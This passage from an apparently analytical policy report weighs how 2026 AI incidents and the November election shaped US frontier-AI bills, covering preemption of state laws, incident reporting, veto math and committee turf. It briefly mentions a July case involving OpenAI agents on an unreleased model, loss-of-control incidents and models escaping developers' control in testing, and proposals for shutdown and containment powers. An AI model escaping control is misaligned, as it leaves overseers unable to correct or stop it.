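| Preemption in the leading House bill | Sponsors narrow the June bar to three subjects and remove its end date | No change | Trahan proposes a floor |
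| Incidents that developers must report | Draft covers stolen weights and loss of control without an injury | No change | Trahan adds near misses |
| New ideas for federal power | Audits and emergency orders | Shutdown capability; containment rules; a Senate draft on blocking unsafe models | Corrective orders; evaluation and liability rules that cover internal development |
| Hearings or votes on the FRONTIER Act | None | None apparent | None apparent |

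The election is a much better explanation for the preemption change than the break-in. Trahan's bill kept its preemption ceiling for almost four months after OpenAI's disclosure, and she replaced it sixteen days after Democrats won the House. Many Democrats had already objected to the ceiling in June, before the break-in. With a majority coming, they no longer needed to accept it to get a bill onto the floor. If Republicans had kept the House, Obernolte's text would probably have remained the starting point.

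The safety provisions show more sign of the incidents, because near misses and slow detection were the weaknesses that the July case exposed. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, called for clearer liability for risks that arise while a company develops a model, even one it never plans to release, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026). OpenAI's agents were running on an unreleased model, so the proposal matches the event closely. He made the proposal while running to lead the Senate's Democrats, after the election gave him the chance.

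The two causes may also be connected, since anxiety about AI could have helped Democrats win. The November exit poll does not show whether it did, because it combined AI with data centers. Crowell & Moring report that voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, which suggests that many had electricity, water and land in mind. A poll with separate questions about safety incidents would be more informative.

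Other events may have added to the pressure in November. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reported that Van Hollen cited recent cyber disruptions and concern about AI hacking. On 18 November, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer asked the administration to investigate nationwide technology outages. His request implies that the cause was still unsettled, so the outages are weak evidence that an AI system had done harm.

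Several newer ideas do not come from the state laws. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed federal charters that AI companies would have to renew every ten years. Congress would have to approve the charters of companies valued at $1 billion or more. Senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim back a permanent AI safety board in the Commerce Department. If these proposals gain support, the state template will become the moderate option. That could help it pass as a compromise, or lead Democrats to regard it as too little.

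### Whether a shock lowers the price of federal duties

Companies want relief from state rules in return for accepting audits, penalties and emergency orders under a federal frontier law. A crisis might let lawmakers get the same duties while displacing less state law, because a company that blocks safety legislation just after a frightening event risks its reputation.

Lieu's record seems to support this. In December 2025 he said that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress had set a "reasonable standard", according to Broadband Breakfast. In November 2026 he would not accept a ceiling, but he still treated uniformity as something to bargain with, asking companies whether they would rather have rules from Washington or from fifty states. The incidents and the election both came between these two positions.

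The reaction of Democrats who joined the bill in July is evidence in the other direction. Subramanyam and Scott Peters of California both sponsored the bill, which would bar states from regulating disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date. Peters praised it for avoiding a "fifty-state patchwork". Subramanyam's comments suggest why an incident can lead legislators to concede more. A legislator who believes there is an emergency may accept a poor bargain to get a bill signed, while a company that can live with the existing state laws has less reason to hurry.

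Sponsors had also narrowed the bill's preemption clause before the break-in. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the broad clause in June but backed the bill after the sponsors confined preemption to catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The sponsors made that concession within seven weeks, in response to ordinary criticism. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, had called preemption a "non-starter", and two union presidents had answered the June draft with a "hard no", according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

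The September Senate draft, which would have required more of companies in return for preemption, is the best evidence that the terms improved between the break-in and the election. But it was only a draft, and no major company is known to have agreed to it.

Industry has not accepted a federal floor. According to Broadband Breakfast, the industry group CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted in support of the July bill, even though the bill included the ceiling that CCIA's members might have been expected to welcome. Its absence does not prove opposition, but NetChoice, another industry group, had criticized the June draft's audits as a risk to trade secrets, so some companies may have decided that uniform rules were not worth the duties.

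The record since July gives only weak support to the idea that an AI incident reduces the concessions needed for a federal deal. Rebecca Kern of The Capitol Forum, a news service, said that Democrats could demand stronger safeguards next year instead of accepting the terms negotiators settled on in the current Congress. Their new majorities are a more obvious source of that leverage than the incidents.

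### Whether a shock makes industry want one rule more

A crisis could also push states to legislate, which would make a single federal rule more valuable to companies. If twenty states responded to a disaster by each requiring a different audit, developers might accept a strict federal audit if it replaced the state ones.

States acted after July, but none appears to have enacted another frontier law like SB 53 since the break-in. California enacted its two auditing laws in September and sued OpenAI in November, and its advisers proposed a power to halt models. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, fifteen days before OpenAI's disclosure, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law despite CCIA's veto request of 7 May. State regulation was therefore already growing before the disclosure.

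Most state legislatures do their main work in the first half of the year, so they have had little opportunity to respond in the past few months. The early months of 2027 will be a better test. Fiefia plans to bring back his Utah bill as a state senator. He won his June primary against a sitting senator by 69.5% to 30.5%, four months after the White House had called his bill "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast. Opposing the White House on AI did not prevent him from winning, though voters may have chosen him for other reasons.

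If many states legislate next year, the election will be part of the reason. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, their first majority since 2011, and gained full control of six more state governments. They also won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Some of the new attorneys general may sue AI companies under older laws, and none of the current federal drafts would prevent such suits.

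Companies wanted uniform rules long before the break-in, so any increase in demand for them since then is hard to detect. CCIA published its estimate of the savings from preemption in November 2025. According to Keith, CCIA's chief executive, Schruers, said at the December panel that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that he wanted consistent standards. If states keep copying one another, companies could get much of that consistency without Congress. Kern pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI had helped shape the New York and Illinois laws, which gives them less reason to back a federal replacement.

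Pressure for a federal law would rise if state laws started to diverge. An incident in which a model injured people might cause them to diverge, because each legislature would want to address the harm to its own residents. The Hugging Face break-in had no such local victims.

### Whether haste hides broad clauses

Critics found the main problems with the preemption clauses quickly, but they had time to do so. Within ten days of the June draft's release, they had attacked its three-year bar on state rules. In July, Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out in a statement on the bill that the new clause had no expiry date and would restrict the states permanently. The group also objected that companies would still decide for themselves whether to release a dangerous model.

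Members of Congress did not have to vote on a rushed text in 2026, so events that year do not show what they would miss under pressure. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the seven weeks between the draft and the bill were quick by the usual standards. However, the sponsors used that time to collect comments, and the pressure of an incident came only at the end.

Some evidence suggests that people misread preemption clauses even when they have months to study them. The Washington Examiner wrote that the June draft would not override a group of state laws that included Illinois's SB 315, although Trahan's office had said that the draft would federalize the Illinois law. In December, Keith's report on the panel said that Fiefia had criticized a three-year bar in the FRONTIER Act, but that limit was in the June draft and is not in the July clause. Either Fiefia, a legislator who specializes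 in this subject, or a reporter covering it had missed a change that was more than four months old and made the clause much more severe in one respect.

The danger would be greatest in a bill like the defense bill, which Congress passes every year and which covers so many subjects that few members can study every provision. In November, supporters of the chip limits were circulating revised language for that bill when it was already near completion. If a disaster led Congress to put a frontier law in such a bill, supporters of a ceiling could add one sentence to several pages of safety rules, and members would have to accept both or vote against the whole bill. A floor could become law the same way, which would trouble companies more than states.

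Congress could agree on the preemption clause before an incident, so that the urgent debate afterward can focus on the safety provisions. Trahan's floor and Obernolte's ceiling are both public, so members could negotiate a compromise now, but they have little incentive to. Democrats expect better terms in January, and supporters of a ceiling may hope that an emergency or a veto threat will get them a better deal.

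### Votes, the veto and committees

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, so Democrats will be at least four votes short with the 56 seats they will hold from January. The data-center bill passed the House 417 to 3 but failed to advance in the Senate, 57 to 43, because Democrats, then in the minority, blocked it. Republicans will be able to block a frontier bill in the same way next year.

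Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, may help secure those votes. He told reporters that he hoped both parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Catastrophic risk is also the subject of the state frontier laws. His remark did not commit him to a text or settle whether he would insist on a ceiling.

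The president can also veto a bill, and if every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Given his administration's efforts against state AI laws, Trump might sign a modest law with a ceiling and veto one with a floor. But a ceiling would now have to get past a House Democratic leadership that includes Lieu. That obstacle is more serious than disagreement about safety plans, although Republicans such as Roy and Maloy also dislike broad preemption and could make a compromise easier.

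A third difficulty is that AI falls under so many committees. Several Democrats want a new panel. In a letter of 19 November, Colorado senator Hickenlooper (2026) asked the candidates for Democratic leader for a "day-one plan for responsible regulation" and suggested a select committee of senators. He also wanted the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement. Van Hollen preferred a joint committee with members from both chambers and promised to pursue basic safety legislation within his first 100 days as majority leader.

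Existing committee leaders have reason to resist a new committee. Cruz said that taking the issue away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Ron Wyden of Oregon, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see details before taking a position. In the House, according to Lau and colleagues, Semafor reported that some incoming chairs were lobbying against a select panel to protect their own authority. Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel. Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected over Van Hollen on 1 December, has not said whether he supports a joint committee.

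A new panel could help members understand an incident, but it would not necessarily speed up a law. Van Hollen's version would leave the writing of legislation to the existing committees, and it might slow legislation if they waited for its findings. A rule change that he endorsed would help more directly by giving some bipartisan bills a faster route to the Senate floor once a committee had approved them. These bills would need a two-thirds majority to pass, rather than the usual 60 votes, so the rule would save time only for bills that already had broad support.

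### Whether the incidents did enough harm

No AI incident in 2026 is known to have caused the mass deaths or billion-dollar damage that the state laws use to define catastrophe. This may explain Congress's slow response. Liccardo complained in September that members were waiting for documented harm, as they had with social media. The earlier toy law followed dangers to children and the drug law followed dozens of deaths, yet both took about a year, so five months without a frontier law is not very surprising.

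The Nvidia scandal complicates this explanation, because it also injured nobody yet produced a bipartisan effort to change the law within weeks. Members were already wary of China's access to advanced chips and broadly agreed on the remedy. They had no such agreement on frontier safety, where the same incident could be used to argue for an audit rule, a shutdown power, a liability law or better security at one company. A more harmful event would make action more likely, but members would still have to choose among those remedies.

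At the December panel, Fiefia doubted that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within twelve months, and EPIC's director, Butler, did not expect a president to sign one in that time. Schruers expected some federal action but questioned how comprehensive it would be. Their doubts concern broad legislation, so a short law on incident reporting could still pass sooner.

Congress can investigate before passing a law. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the inquiries that lawmakers have promised to pursue, and Democratic committee chairs can issue subpoenas from January. Lau and colleagues report that the Democrats' oversight agenda includes how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Hearings could establish how often developers lose control of models in testing and which of those events the state definitions miss. Congress would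 need those facts to decide whether to copy the state incident rules or write broader ones.
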